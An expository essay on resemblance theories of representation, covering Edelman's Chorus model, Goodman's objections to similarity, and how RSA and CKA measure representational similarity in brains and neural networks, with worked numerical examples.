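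They gave the example of the sequences 101010101010 and 010101010101, which differ at every position, though people find them alike because both alternate. We can say that perception preserves their similarity if we count "alternating" as a feature of the world, but then we are choosing the measure to suit the perception. Hahn and colleagues (2003) later proposed measuring the similarity of two representations by the length of the shortest program that turns one into the other. By this measure the two sequences are similar, because the program only has to swap every digit.

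One of Edelman's two replies was that the mathematics still works if a second observer takes the place of the world, provided the mapping between the two observers is smooth and loses no dimensions. This is a weaker claim, because two observers can share a similarity structure that distorts the objects.

Edelman's other reply was that shape, at least, has an objective geometry. If you shift, turn and resize a plum to fit a lawnmower as closely as possible, a large mismatch remains, while the mismatch between a plum and a melon is much smaller. This is a good answer for rigid shapes of the same general kind. But the calculation requires matching points on one object to points on the other, and there is no obvious way to do this for a plum and a lawnmower. It also counts a bent object as a different shape. Edelman discusses Salvador Dalí's drooping clocks, which people see as deformed clocks,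 and accepts that some purposes call for a measure that tolerates bending, so someone still has to choose which measure to use.

The philosopher Jaap van Brakel made this point with the Cheyenne word *vovetas*, which he said covers black vultures, nighthawks, swarms of dragonflies and tornadoes. A trainer could teach Chorus this category as well as "cow". Edelman accepted that, but replied that grouping vultures with tornadoes does little to help prediction, which he considered the main reason to have categories. On his view, the right similarities are partly those that serve a purpose.

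Hahn and Chater's objection does not make the experiments circular. Cutzu and Edelman fixed the parameters before they collected any judgments, and the judgments could have failed to match them, as they partly did for the scrambled shapes. The results show that people's similarity space for these animals is close to one particular parameter space, but not that this space measures similarity objectively.

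### Are parts and their arrangement lost?

A module's response is a single number that combines all the ways a stimulus resembles the prototype. Peter Földiák objected that if the giraffe's vector shows similarity to a camel and a leopard, we can't tell from it whether the animal is a spotted grazer or a predator with a hump. Edelman answered that someone who had never seen a giraffe couldn't tell whether it was about to hunt or graze either, and would have to learn this from its behaviour. But anyone looking at a giraffe can see that it has no hump, so his answer only addresses the question about diet.

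Robert Goldstone argued that ignoring parts is also wasteful. He imagined objects made of five parts, drawn from 15 kinds, with eight possible relations between parts. By his count, a system that stored every object whole would need (15 × 8)⁵ representations, or about 25 billion, while one that represented parts and relations separately would need only 15 + 8 = 23 elements. The comparison slightly overstates the problem for Chorus, which does not store a module for every object it can represent, but it shows why a system with explicit parts handles new combinations better. Nathan Intrator added the case of a telephone on or off the hook, where a tiny change in overall shape makes a large practical difference.

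Edelman conceded that Chorus does not represent structure explicitly. He suggested giving each module several versions that respond to different places in the visual field. One version of the cow module might respond to a cow-like shape above where the eyes are looking, and another to one below it. The pattern of responses would carry some information about where each fragment is. This was only a conjecture in 1998, but the rival models, which build objects from generic parts, had worked only on about a dozen hand-labelled drawings of simple two-part shapes.

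### Does the vector represent an individual object?

Edelman's article opens with the question of what makes an observer's inner state refer to a cat on a mat. He answers that modules trained on cats respond when a cat is there. Bradley Stuart thought this left little more than an internal name. Training makes the modules insensitive to an object's position and orientation, but a robot needs both to pick up a cup. Stuart's commentary arrived too late for a reply in that issue, but in his replies to others Edelman mentions a newer version of Chorus that could estimate the orientation of an object it had previously seen from only one side. This answers part of the objection, though the vector of similarities alone does not provide that information.

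Cyril Latimer doubted that Chorus represents anything. He held that a representation must represent something to someone, and that a brain has no inner observer. Edelman replied that a state can represent an object to the rest of the system if the system uses it that way. He added that the evidence for this is stronger when experimenters stimulate the relevant part of the brain and the animal's perception changes accordingly. His reply is close to O'Brien and Opie's account of the interpreter, and it makes content depend on the readout as well as on similarity.

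What a vector represents also depends on facts other than similarity, as the earlier example shows. If an engineer swaps the outputs of the cow and tuna modules, the giraffe evokes (0.32, 0.88, 0.12) and the manatee (0.78, 0.29, 0.11). These vectors are still 0.75 apart, and the distances between all other pairs are also unchanged, so the distances alone cannot reveal the swap. But a readout that uses the first number to measure closeness to a cow will now wrongly rank the manatee as more cow-like than the giraffe. The vector locates an individual shape only because each number has a fixed connection to a particular prototype, and that connection comes from the module's training and the causes of its responses.

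## Do Goodman's objections to resemblance also defeat second-order resemblance?

Edelman's theory and O'Brien and Opie's both depend on a kind of resemblance, and many philosophers believe that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman discredited resemblance as an explanation of representation. He made his case in *Languages of Art* (1968), which is mainly about pictures and other artworks, and in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), which extends it to metaphor, prediction and scientific experiments. Four of his premises bear on theories of content:

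- Resemblance is reflexive (everything resembles itself) and symmetric (if A resembles B, then B resembles A), but representation is neither.
- Resemblance is not sufficient for representation.
- Any two things resemble each other in some respect.
- A claim that two things are similar has no definite meaning until someone names the respect.

Goodman mainly targeted first-order resemblance, so his arguments may not apply to a match between relations, but there is reason to expect that some will. In their survey of theories of scientific models, Frigg and Nguyen (2017) call the structuralist approach, which appeals to shared structure, the "modern-day cousin" of the similarity approach.

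### Reflexivity and symmetry

A painting may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke does not represent the painting, although each resembles the other equally. Isomorphism has the same problem. If a mapping from vehicles to objects preserves relations in both directions, so does the reverse mapping from objects to vehicles. If isomorphism were enough for representation, air temperatures would therefore represent the curvatures of a thermostat's strip. Every system would also represent itself, because pairing each member with itself is an isomorphism.

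The weaker definition of second-order resemblance is not always symmetric, since it requires only that relations among the vehicles carry over to the objects. On a street map that leaves out some alleys, every line corresponds to a street, but some streets have no line. This asymmetry doesn't explain why the map represents the town rather than the town representing the map, because a map that shows every street and adds a few imaginary ones has the opposite asymmetry and still represents the town.

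The argument therefore refutes the view that representation is just second-order resemblance, but it does not show that resemblance plays no part in representation. A symmetric relation combined with an asymmetric one can be asymmetric overall. For example, a photocopy and its original resemble each other equally, but only the photocopy is a copy of the other, because being a copy also involves coming from the original.

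### Resemblance without representation

Goodman points out that one dime is not a picture of another, and a girl does not represent her twin sister. Thermostats provide a second-order example. The curvatures of two bimetallic strips from the same production line may match each other more closely than either strip's curvatures match the temperatures, but neither strip represents the other.

A defender could add that the vehicle must also refer to the object. Goodman anticipates this reply by describing a page that begins and ends with the words "the final seven words on this page". The phrase at the top refers to the phrase at the bottom and looks exactly like it, but is not a picture of it.

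A similar case is possible with relations. Suppose a railway company numbers its stations in the order they opened, and each new station happens to be higher than the last. The numbers refer to the stations and mirror their order by altitude, but they do not represent altitude, because no one uses them to find out which station is higher. Reference and resemblance are therefore not enough for representation, because the system also has to rely on the resemblance.

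### Does everything resemble everything?

Goodman supports this premise by counting shared properties. He treats a property as the class of things that have it, so every class, however arbitrary, gives its members a property in common. If a plum, a melon and a lawnmower were the only things in the universe, the plum and the melon would share two classes, one of just the pair and one of all three. The plum and the lawnmower would also share two. In a universe of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so no pair is more alike than any other.

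Second-order resemblance would also be trivial if any set of pairs counted as a relation, because some isomorphism would then exist between any two sets of equal size. O'Brien and Opie allow only physical relations among the vehicles, which prevents this if the theory also restricts the relations among the represented objects.

A match can then fail. Suppose a theory allows only distances, with no two equal, and requires only that the distances among the vehicles come in the same order as those among the objects. With three vehicles and three objects, some pairing always works, because three distances can come in six orders and there are six possible pairings. With four of each, the six distances can come in 720 orders, but there are only 24 pairings. If every order is equally likely, the chance that some pairing works is 1 in 30. With five of each, it is 1 in 30,240. In an RSA experiment,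 the chance is lower still, because the researcher must pair each pattern with the stimulus that evoked it.

Goodman's premise therefore does not hold for theories that restrict which relations count. But the restriction makes accidental matches less likely without ruling them out. A thermostat's curvatures can still match the weights of four parcels, since both sets of relations are physical.

### Respects and weights

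Goodman compares similarity with motion because both are relative. Someone sitting on a moving train is still relative to the train but moving relative to the ground. In the same way, two suitcases may be alike to a pilot, who cares about their weight, but not to a passenger, who cares about whose they are. But Goodman thinks similarity has a problem that motion doesn't, because the word "similar" becomes redundant once we name the respect in which things are similar. Saying that two suitcases are similar in weighing 20 kg means only that both weigh 20 kg.

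The charge of redundancy is a weak objection to second-order resemblance. Goodman complained that people mean something different each time they say "is similar to". Second-order resemblance, however, has a general definition in terms of mappings. A theorist could also drop the word "resemblance" and say only that differences in curvature are proportional to differences in temperature, and that fact would still help to explain why the thermostat works.

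Goodman's demand that we specify the respect in which things resemble each other is harder to answer, because we still have to choose which relations to compare and how to measure them. For example, we can score the differences in size and colour between a red snooker ball, a yellow tennis ball and a large orange-red balloon from 0 to 1, and calculate overall dissimilarity as a weighted sum of the two scores. The table gives this sum first with weights of 0.8 for size and 0.2 for colour, then with the weights reversed. The last column gives the distances among the patterns that the three objects evoke in an imaginary network.

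| Pair | Size difference | Colour difference | Mostly size | Mostly colour | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snooker ball and tennis ball | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| Snooker ball and balloon | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Tennis ball and balloon | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.7 |

The snooker ball is most like the tennis ball when size counts for more, and most like the balloon when colour does. The network's distances correlate at 0.98 with the dissimilarities that give more weight to size and at −0.18 with those that give more weight to colour, although the network and the objects are the same in both comparisons.

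Restricting the comparison to physical relations does not settle the weights, since size and colour are both physical. The problem can arise even with a single physical quantity. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D beside it or the C above. Middle C is at about 262 hertz, the D at 294 and the higher C at 523, so the D is much closer in frequency. But the two Cs are an octave apart, and musicians treat them as versions of the same note.

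Researchers can also get a measure of similarity by asking people to judge it. Goodman thought such experiments create a standard of similarity rather than discover one, because everyday judgments vary too much to check the results against.

Even when we have settled the respect in which items are compared, a table of pairwise similarities doesn't show whether they all share a property. Goodman describes three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Three discs that are each half red, with the other halves green, black and white, would produce the same table because each pair again shares exactly one colour, yet all three share red. An RDM is also a table of pairs, so a tight cluster in it doesn't prove that the items have any one property in common.

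### Decock and Douven's defence

The philosophers Lieven Decock and Igor Douven accept that similarity depends on context but deny that this makes it useless. They appeal to two theories that make the context part of the calculation. In the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A \ B) − βf(B \ A),

where A ∩ B is the set of features the two objects share, A \ B is the set that only a has, and B \ A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The context determines which features count and how much.

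On this theory, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. People typically judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Suppose the two countries share 5 features, North Korea has 2 of its own and China has 8, all equally prominent. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1 − 0.8 = 3.2, and China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.2 = 0.8. Goodman's claim that resemblance is symmetric is therefore doubtful for people's judgments. This asymmetry doesn't rescue the resemblance theory, since neither country represents the other. Ordinary distances can't capture it, because they are the same in both directions.

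The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors still models similarity as distance, but he replaces the single similarity space with many, one for each respect, such as colour. The context selects the relevant spaces and stretches or shrinks their axes, much as the weights did for the balls. Decock and Douven note in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared* that similarity is basic for Gärdenfors, whereas Tversky's theory could be said to reduce it to identity. They do not see this as a reason to prefer Tversky's theory. If they are right, Goodman's counting argument is much weaker, because similarity need not consist in counting shared properties. Decock and Douven also deny that every arbitrary class has to count as a property.

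This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is too ill-defined for science, but it is less useful for a theory of content. People's interests set the context when they compare countries, but a pattern of activity in a network has no interests. If size counts for more than colour because the network represents size, the theory assumes the content it was supposed to explain.

There are two ways to answer Goodman. One is to say that some similarities are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's interests. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, argues that Gärdenfors's approach needs a robust notion of this kind of naturalness to justify reasoning by more than its practical success. The other is to let the task determine how much each respect of similarity counts. A machine that packs balls into boxes fails when it confuses their sizes but not when it confuses their colours, and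 we can establish this without first knowing what its states represent. The second option is more promising for a theory of content, because different systems plausibly represent the same balls in different respects.

### Resemblance as one part of representation

Few defenders of resemblance think it is sufficient. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, accept Goodman's point and add two conditions. The match has to guide the system's actions towards the target, and the system has to be able to detect its own errors. Frogs may not meet the second condition. They apparently don't notice any inconsistency when they swallow a dummy instead of a bug, so Mamak and Miłkowski doubt that frogs' "bug detectors" represent anything. A simple thermostat would fail this condition too, because it has no way to check its strip.

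Such conditions make the system the interpreter, as O'Brien and Opie do. Goodman's own theory of pictures also depends on more than the picture and its object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005), he held that pictures denote their subjects, roughly as names do, and that how a symbol refers depends on its symbol system. The philosopher Mauricio Suárez rejects both similarity and isomorphism as theories of scientific representation, and according to Downes, his alternative depends on the perspective of the person doing the representing. Neither theory applies easily to inner states, because no person reads them.

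Use by the system is meant to provide the direction that resemblance lacks. Causal influence alone would not provide it, because warm air bends the strip and the strip also warms the air through the heater. However, the thermostat has the function of controlling the air's temperature, while the air has no function of bending the strip. This answers the objection from symmetry, but the direction comes entirely from function.

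An actual match is probably not necessary for content either. Goodman observed that people can grade pictures of unicorns as more or less realistic, although there are no unicorns to resemble. Likewise, a map of an invented island can place the harbour north of the volcano. Inaccurate maps of real islands also have content, even though they don't match the islands.

A resemblance theory can deal with these cases if it requires a rule of correspondence instead of an actual match. The rule specifies which relation among the vehicles corresponds to which relation in the target, as "higher on the page" corresponds to "further north" on most maps. The content is that the target is arranged as the vehicles and the rule imply, and a match is necessary only for that content to be true. On this version of the theory, a measured match between a network and a domain is evidence that if the network represents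 the domain, it does so accurately, but whether it represents the domain is a separate question.

### Can degrees of match make a content true or false?

Resemblance comes in degrees, but the belief that it is raining is either true or false. In the blog post *Anxiety about the internal*, Jacobson argues that the similarities RSA measures do not amount to content, largely because similarity does not provide "bivalent satisfaction conditions", which divide all possible situations into those that make a state true and those that make it false. She thinks neuroscientists use "representation" in an older sense, in which a paint sample represents a colour by having it, without being about anything.

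A commenter named Dan replied that similarity can at least provide conditions of accuracy, given a definite target and a measure of closeness. A toddler's blocky aeroplane is a less accurate model of a particular aircraft than a hobbyist's kit, although there is no point at which a model changes from false to true. Mamak and Miłkowski also hold that we can use degrees of similarity to evaluate accuracy.

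A numerical example suggests that truth and degrees of accuracy are compatible. Suppose three towns are 10, 20 and 25 km apart. One map gives the distances as 11, 19 and 26 km, and another gives 15, 15 and 25 km. Both are strictly false, but the first is off by 1 km on average and the second by about 3.3 km. Each map's content specifies exact distances, which are right or wrong, and the degree of match measures how far off they are.

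The choice of measure matters here too, since a driver interested only in the longest distance would do better with the second map. Correlation, the usual measure in RSA, would be a poor choice for these maps, because a third map with distances of 20, 40 and 50 km would correlate perfectly with the true distances even though every figure is wrong.

In reply to Dan, Jacobson objected that isomorphism is "cheap and plentiful", and that she didn't want to count blades of grass as accurate about one another. The requirement of use excludes the grass, since nothing uses one blade to guide its behaviour towards another. Her other example is harder to answer. Someone who picks up a friend's anger feels angry too, and Jacobson thinks it would be wrong to call that feeling inaccurate, even if the friend was not really angry. Dan asked whether it would make sense to speak of accuracy if the feeling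 had the function of simulating the friend's emotion. It plausibly would, but then the function makes the friend's emotion the standard for the feeling's accuracy, and similarity is only a measure of how closely the feeling meets that standard.

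## What do RSA and CKA measure?

If resemblance comes in degrees, a theory that relies on it needs a way to measure the degree. Neuroscientists mostly use RSA, and machine-learning researchers mostly use centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both methods compare two systems' responses to the same stimuli and produce a single number. That number also depends, sometimes heavily, on the researcher's choices and the amount of data.

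### From stimuli to an RDM

In an RSA study, the researcher presents a set of stimuli, such as 50 photographs, to both systems and records the pattern of activity that each photograph evokes. In a brain, the pattern might be how often each neuron fires just after the photograph appears, or the estimated response of each fMRI voxel in a region.

Next, the researcher chooses a measure of distance between patterns. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main options. Euclidean (straight-line) distance uses the raw differences in activity. Correlation distance, the classic choice in RSA, is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two patterns across the units. It ignores each pattern's average activity and how widely activity varies across the units. This can mislead. If a brain region responds to neither of two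 stimuli, the measured patterns are pure noise, so their correlation is about 0 and their distance is about 1, although no classifier could tell the stimuli apart. Mahalanobis distance avoids this by measuring differences relative to the noise, so a difference counts for less if responses to a single stimulus vary just as much from one presentation to the next.

Noise also makes measured distances too large on average. It pushes the two patterns being compared in random directions, which in a space with many dimensions usually moves them further apart. If the noise is independent and equally strong for every stimulus, it adds the same amount to every squared distance and doesn't change their order, but if its strength varies between stimuli, the order can change.

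Researchers can remove this bias by presenting each stimulus in at least two separate runs. They take the difference between two patterns in each run, multiply the two differences unit by unit, and add up the products. Suppose two stimuli evoke identical patterns in two units, but noise makes the difference (0.3, −0.2) in one run and (−0.1, 0.2) in the other. The ordinary squared distances are 0.13 and 0.05, while the cross-validated distance is 0.3 × (−0.1) + (−0.2) × 0.2 = −0.07. Van den Bosch and colleagues advise against replacing negative distances with zero, because the negative errors cancel the positive ones.

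The RDM contains the distance for each pair of stimuli. For n stimuli, it has n(n − 1)/2 separate entries, so 50 photographs give 1,225.

### Comparing two RDMs

To illustrate the remaining steps, suppose two systems have one unit each. In response to the same four stimuli, the unit's activities are 0, 1, 2 and 4 in system 1 and 0, 1, 4 and 16 in system 2.

| Stimuli | Distance in system 1 | Distance in system 2 |
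|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 12 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns of distances is 0.89. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks of the distances, is 0.97. It is below 1 because of ties; for example, stimulus 2 is equally far from stimuli 1 and 3 in system 1, but not in system 2. A rank correlation is better when a model predicts only the order of the distances, for instance that two faces are closer together than a face and a chair.

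The usual p-value for a correlation doesn't apply here because each stimulus affects three of the six distances, so the distances are not independent. Researchers can instead shuffle the stimulus labels in one system and recompute the correlation, as Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) did in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* when they compared models with brains. Four stimuli have 24 possible orders, and only the original gives a correlation as high as 0.89. The p-value is therefore 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest possible with four stimuli.

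The five shuffled orders that leave stimulus 4 in place still give correlations between 0.69 and 0.84. Much of the agreement therefore comes from stimulus 4 being far from the rest in both systems.

A significant result of this kind rules out only the hypothesis that the two systems' distances are unrelated. In studies with several participants, researchers often correlate each participant's RDM with the model's instead, and test whether the average correlation is above zero. A significant result on this test supports a conclusion about other people who see the same stimuli. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, a conclusion about other stimuli requires bootstrapping, in which the researcher repeatedly draws random samples from the stimuli and recomputes the score.

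### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not correlate at 1 with brain data, because measurements are noisy and people differ. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, therefore compare models against a noise ceiling, an estimate of the score that the true model would achieve. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* calculates the ceiling's upper bound as the average correlation between each participant's RDM and the mean RDM of all participants. It calculates the lower bound the same way, but excludes that participant from the mean.

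In this example, three participants have RDMs with three entries each.

| Participant | Distances | Correlation with mean of all | Correlation with mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| C | 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The upper bound is too high because each participant's own noise is part of the mean. The lower bound is too low because a mean of two participants is a poorer estimate of the shared geometry than a mean of three. A model with an average correlation of 0.5 would fall between the bounds, so these data could not rule it out.

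Reaching the noise ceiling is a limited achievement, because noisier data have a lower ceiling that more models can reach. Two models with quite different geometries can both reach it, and then only better data or different stimuli can distinguish them.

### Humans and monkeys

In a well-known early use of RSA, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of humans and monkeys. The stimuli were 92 pictures of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, animals, fruit and tools. The human data came from fMRI scans of four people, and the monkey data came from recordings of 674 individual IT cells in two animals.

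The monkey recordings came from a larger experiment with 1,084 pictures, which Tanaka (2017) describes in *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017*. His team recorded only one or two cells at a time over several months, so each monkey "pattern" combines responses from cells that were mostly recorded on different days. This is acceptable for comparing average responses, but it loses any information in how the cells vary together from moment to moment.

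The RDMs of the two species correlated at 0.49 across the 4,186 pairs of pictures. In both species, the patterns formed two main clusters, one for animate and one for inanimate objects, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters within the animate one. The similarities among individual pictures within a category also matched between species.

The match within categories matters because two systems that both separate animals from tools can have a sizeable correlation between their RDMs even if they arrange the animals in unrelated ways. The overall match is partial, since a correlation of 0.49 means that one RDM linearly accounts for about 24% of the variance in the other. Without a noise ceiling, we can't tell how much of the remainder is noise and how much is a difference between the species. The correlation also doesn't show which properties of the pictures produced the clusters, since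 animate and inanimate objects also differ in shape and texture.

### Linear CKA

Simon Kornblith, Mohammad Norouzi, Honglak Lee and Geoffrey Hinton introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks in *Similarity of neural network representations revisited* (2019). Machine-learning researchers had already used the formula to choose kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that would identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights. CKA did this much more reliably than earlier measures based on canonical correlation.

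CKA works with any kernel. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, name two common choices, the dot product of two patterns and a bell-shaped function of the distance between them. The dot product gives linear CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X contains the activities of system 1, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and Y contains those of system 2 in the same layout. Both are centred by subtracting each unit's average activity across the stimuli from its column. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

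YᵀX has one entry for each pairing of a unit in system 2 with a unit in system 1. The entry is large if the two units' activities rise and fall together across the stimuli. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries, so it measures how much the two systems vary together. XᵀX and YᵀY contain the same kind of entries for pairs of units within one system. Dividing by their norms keeps the score between 0 and 1, and any system that varies at all scores 1 when compared with itself.

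In the example with four stimuli, the centred activities are −1.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 2.25 in system 1, and −5.25, −4.25, −1.25 and 10.75 in system 2. Each system has one unit, so each matrix product is a single number. YᵀX is 36.25, XᵀX is 8.75 and YᵀY is 162.75. CKA is therefore 36.25² / (8.75 × 162.75), or 0.92. The correlation between the two units' activities is 0.96, and CKA is the square of that correlation because each system has only one unit.

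### How RSA and CKA are related

The formula compares units, but it can be rewritten as a comparison of stimuli. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K is the dot product of the centred patterns for two stimuli in system 1, and L contains the same for system 2. CKA's numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in K and L, and its denominator is the product of the two matrices' norms. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang et al., 2025) describes it as essentially measuring that angle.

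Dot products and distances contain the same information about centred patterns. If K is the matrix of dot products, the squared distance between the patterns for stimuli i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. To recover K from a table of squared distances, we take each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½.

For instance, the squared distance between stimuli 1 and 4 in system 1 is 16. The means of their rows, including each stimulus's zero distance to itself, are 5.25 and 7.25, and the mean of the whole table is 4.375. The result is −½ × (16 − 5.25 − 7.25 + 4.375) = −3.94, which equals the product of the two centred activities, −1.75 × 2.25.

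Linear CKA is therefore a version of RSA. It uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the rows and columns of the RDMs, and compares the centred RDMs by the cosine of the angle between them. Ordinary RSA usually skips this centring and leaves out the diagonal. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe another link. The errors in an RDM are correlated, because distances that involve the same stimulus rely on the same measurements. If the RSA comparison corrects for this correlation, and the noise is independent and equally strong throughout, the resulting cosine equals linear CKA.

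RSA and CKA often agree, but not always. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scored the same brain data with several measures. Across small areas of cortex, scores from Pearson RSA correlated at 0.99 with those from Spearman RSA and at 0.91 with those from CKA. CKA gave higher scores than RSA in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower scores in early visual areas. The study attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to the few directions in activation space along which the patterns vary most.

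### What changes the score?

Both measures ignore some differences between systems. If RSA uses Euclidean distance and a correlation, neither score changes when we

- rotate or reflect all of a system's patterns in activation space,
- multiply all its activities by the same positive number,
- add a constant to a unit's activity for every stimulus, or
- reorder its units.

Swapping the cow and tuna modules in Edelman's model, for example, would leave both scores unchanged.

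RSA with correlation distance, by contrast, depends on how the patterns line up with the units. Consider the patterns (1, 2) and (3, 2). Activity goes up from the first unit to the second in one pattern and down in the other, so their correlation is −1 and their correlation distance is 2. After a 45-degree anticlockwise rotation, the patterns are about (−0.71, 2.12) and (0.71, 3.54). Activity now goes up in both, so the correlation distance is 0. The rotation doesn't change the Euclidean distance, which is still 2.

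Both measures are sensitive to stretching along some directions more than others. Suppose network P has two uncorrelated units whose activities vary equally, and network Q has the same two units plus eight more copies of the second. The copies add no information, but the CKA between P and Q is only 0.78. The networks would count as equivalent under the standard that *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) calls weak alignment, which requires only that a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activities into the other's.

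Kornblith and colleagues had a good reason to make CKA sensitive to some linear differences. If a network has at least as many units as there are stimuli, a linear map can generally turn its patterns into any other set of patterns, so a measure that ignored all linear differences would score nearly all such networks as identical. But this sensitivity also makes CKA depend on how many units carry each piece of information, which may not matter for a readout that can give each unit any weight.

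The choice of stimuli can matter as much as the choice of measure. If we drop stimulus 4 from the earlier example, the Pearson correlation between the RDMs falls from 0.89 to 0.76, while CKA stays at 0.92. If we drop stimulus 3 instead, the correlation rises to 0.96 and CKA to 0.97. The systems have not changed, so each score describes a pair of systems only in relation to a set of stimuli.

### Scores that rise with size

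CKA can be high even if two networks' responses are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance-level score increases with the number of units relative to the number of stimuli. If two networks with d units each respond to n stimuli with independent Gaussian noise, and both numbers are large, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 stimuli, that is about 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. The chance-level score is lower in most real networks, because correlated units behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but wide networks still score higher by chance than narrow ones.

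Gröger and colleagues expect measures that use all pairwise distances to have a similar problem. Whether RSA has it depends on how the researcher compares the RDMs. The Pearson correlation between the off-diagonal entries averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles of the stimuli, so it has no such baseline. The cosine between two RDMs of ordinary distances has one, because those distances are all positive.

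Another bias arises when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs of layers, and the highest of 288 chance scores is likely to be well above the average chance score. Deeper networks can therefore seem more similar just because there are more pairs to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the stimuli many times, recompute the score each time and find a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score s is above t, the calibrated score is (s − t)/(1 − t). Otherwise it is zero. For example, a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.17. A researcher who reports the best layer match has to repeat the whole search for that match on each shuffle.

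The correction can change a study's conclusion. Gröger and colleagues reanalysed 204 pairs of vision and language models and found that the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Much of the original correlation probably came from the size of the models.

### Too few stimuli or neurons

Some corrections change the CKA formula. The standard calculation includes the dot product of each pattern with itself, which inflates the score when there are few stimuli. The usual correction leaves these terms out. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy et al., 2024) applies it to comparisons of brains and models.

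The usual correction to CKA is not enough when an experimenter has recorded only some of a region's neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the denominator still includes terms that compare each neuron with itself. These terms make the denominator too large, so the corrected CKA score tends to be too low when the sample of neurons is small. Chun and colleagues also remove these terms.

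Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove the bias entirely. They study a related measure that does have one, the squared distance between the two centred stimulus-by-stimulus matrices. They don't claim that this measure is better in general, and unlike CKA, it changes if all of one system's activities double.

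Xiong and colleagues also recommend sampling about as many stimuli as neurons, unless one is much harder to add. The variance of their estimate has an upper bound that shrinks with 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, where M is the number of stimuli and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems. If an experimenter can collect 10,000 responses from each system, this sum is 0.201 with 1,000 stimuli and 10 neurons per system, and 0.03 with 100 stimuli and 100 neurons per system. If noise is correlated across neurons, as it often is in brains, an unbiased estimate also requires presenting each stimulus at least twice.

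## Which shared structure counts: distances, their order or neighbourhoods?

Two systems with a CKA of exactly 1 have the same distances, apart from scale. A diagram of an underground railway matches the real railway much less closely, but passengers still find their way with it. A theory that bases content on second-order resemblance therefore has to specify how much structure vehicles and targets must share.

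### Three grades of match

We can define each grade by the changes that leave it intact.

- A metric match survives shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, so it keeps the ratios of all distances.
- An ordinal match survives any change that keeps the distances in the same order from smallest to largest.
- A topological match survives any bending or stretching that keeps neighbours together and doesn't join separate parts.

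Topology describes continuous shapes, but a finite set of stimuli is a set of separate points. Researchers therefore link nearby points and compare the links. One way is to use the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points.

Suppose stimuli A, B, C and D evoke activities of 0, 1, 3 and 7 in a one-unit system. A second one-unit system responds to them with 0, 2, 6 and 14, a third with 0, 2, 5 and 25, and a fourth with 0, 5, 6 and 8.

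| | Original | Metric match | Ordinal match | Topological match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance A to B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Distance A to C | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Distance A to D | 7 | 14 | 25 | 8 |
| Distance B to C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Distance B to D | 6 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Distance C to D | 4 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Linear CKA with original | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Spearman RSA with original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

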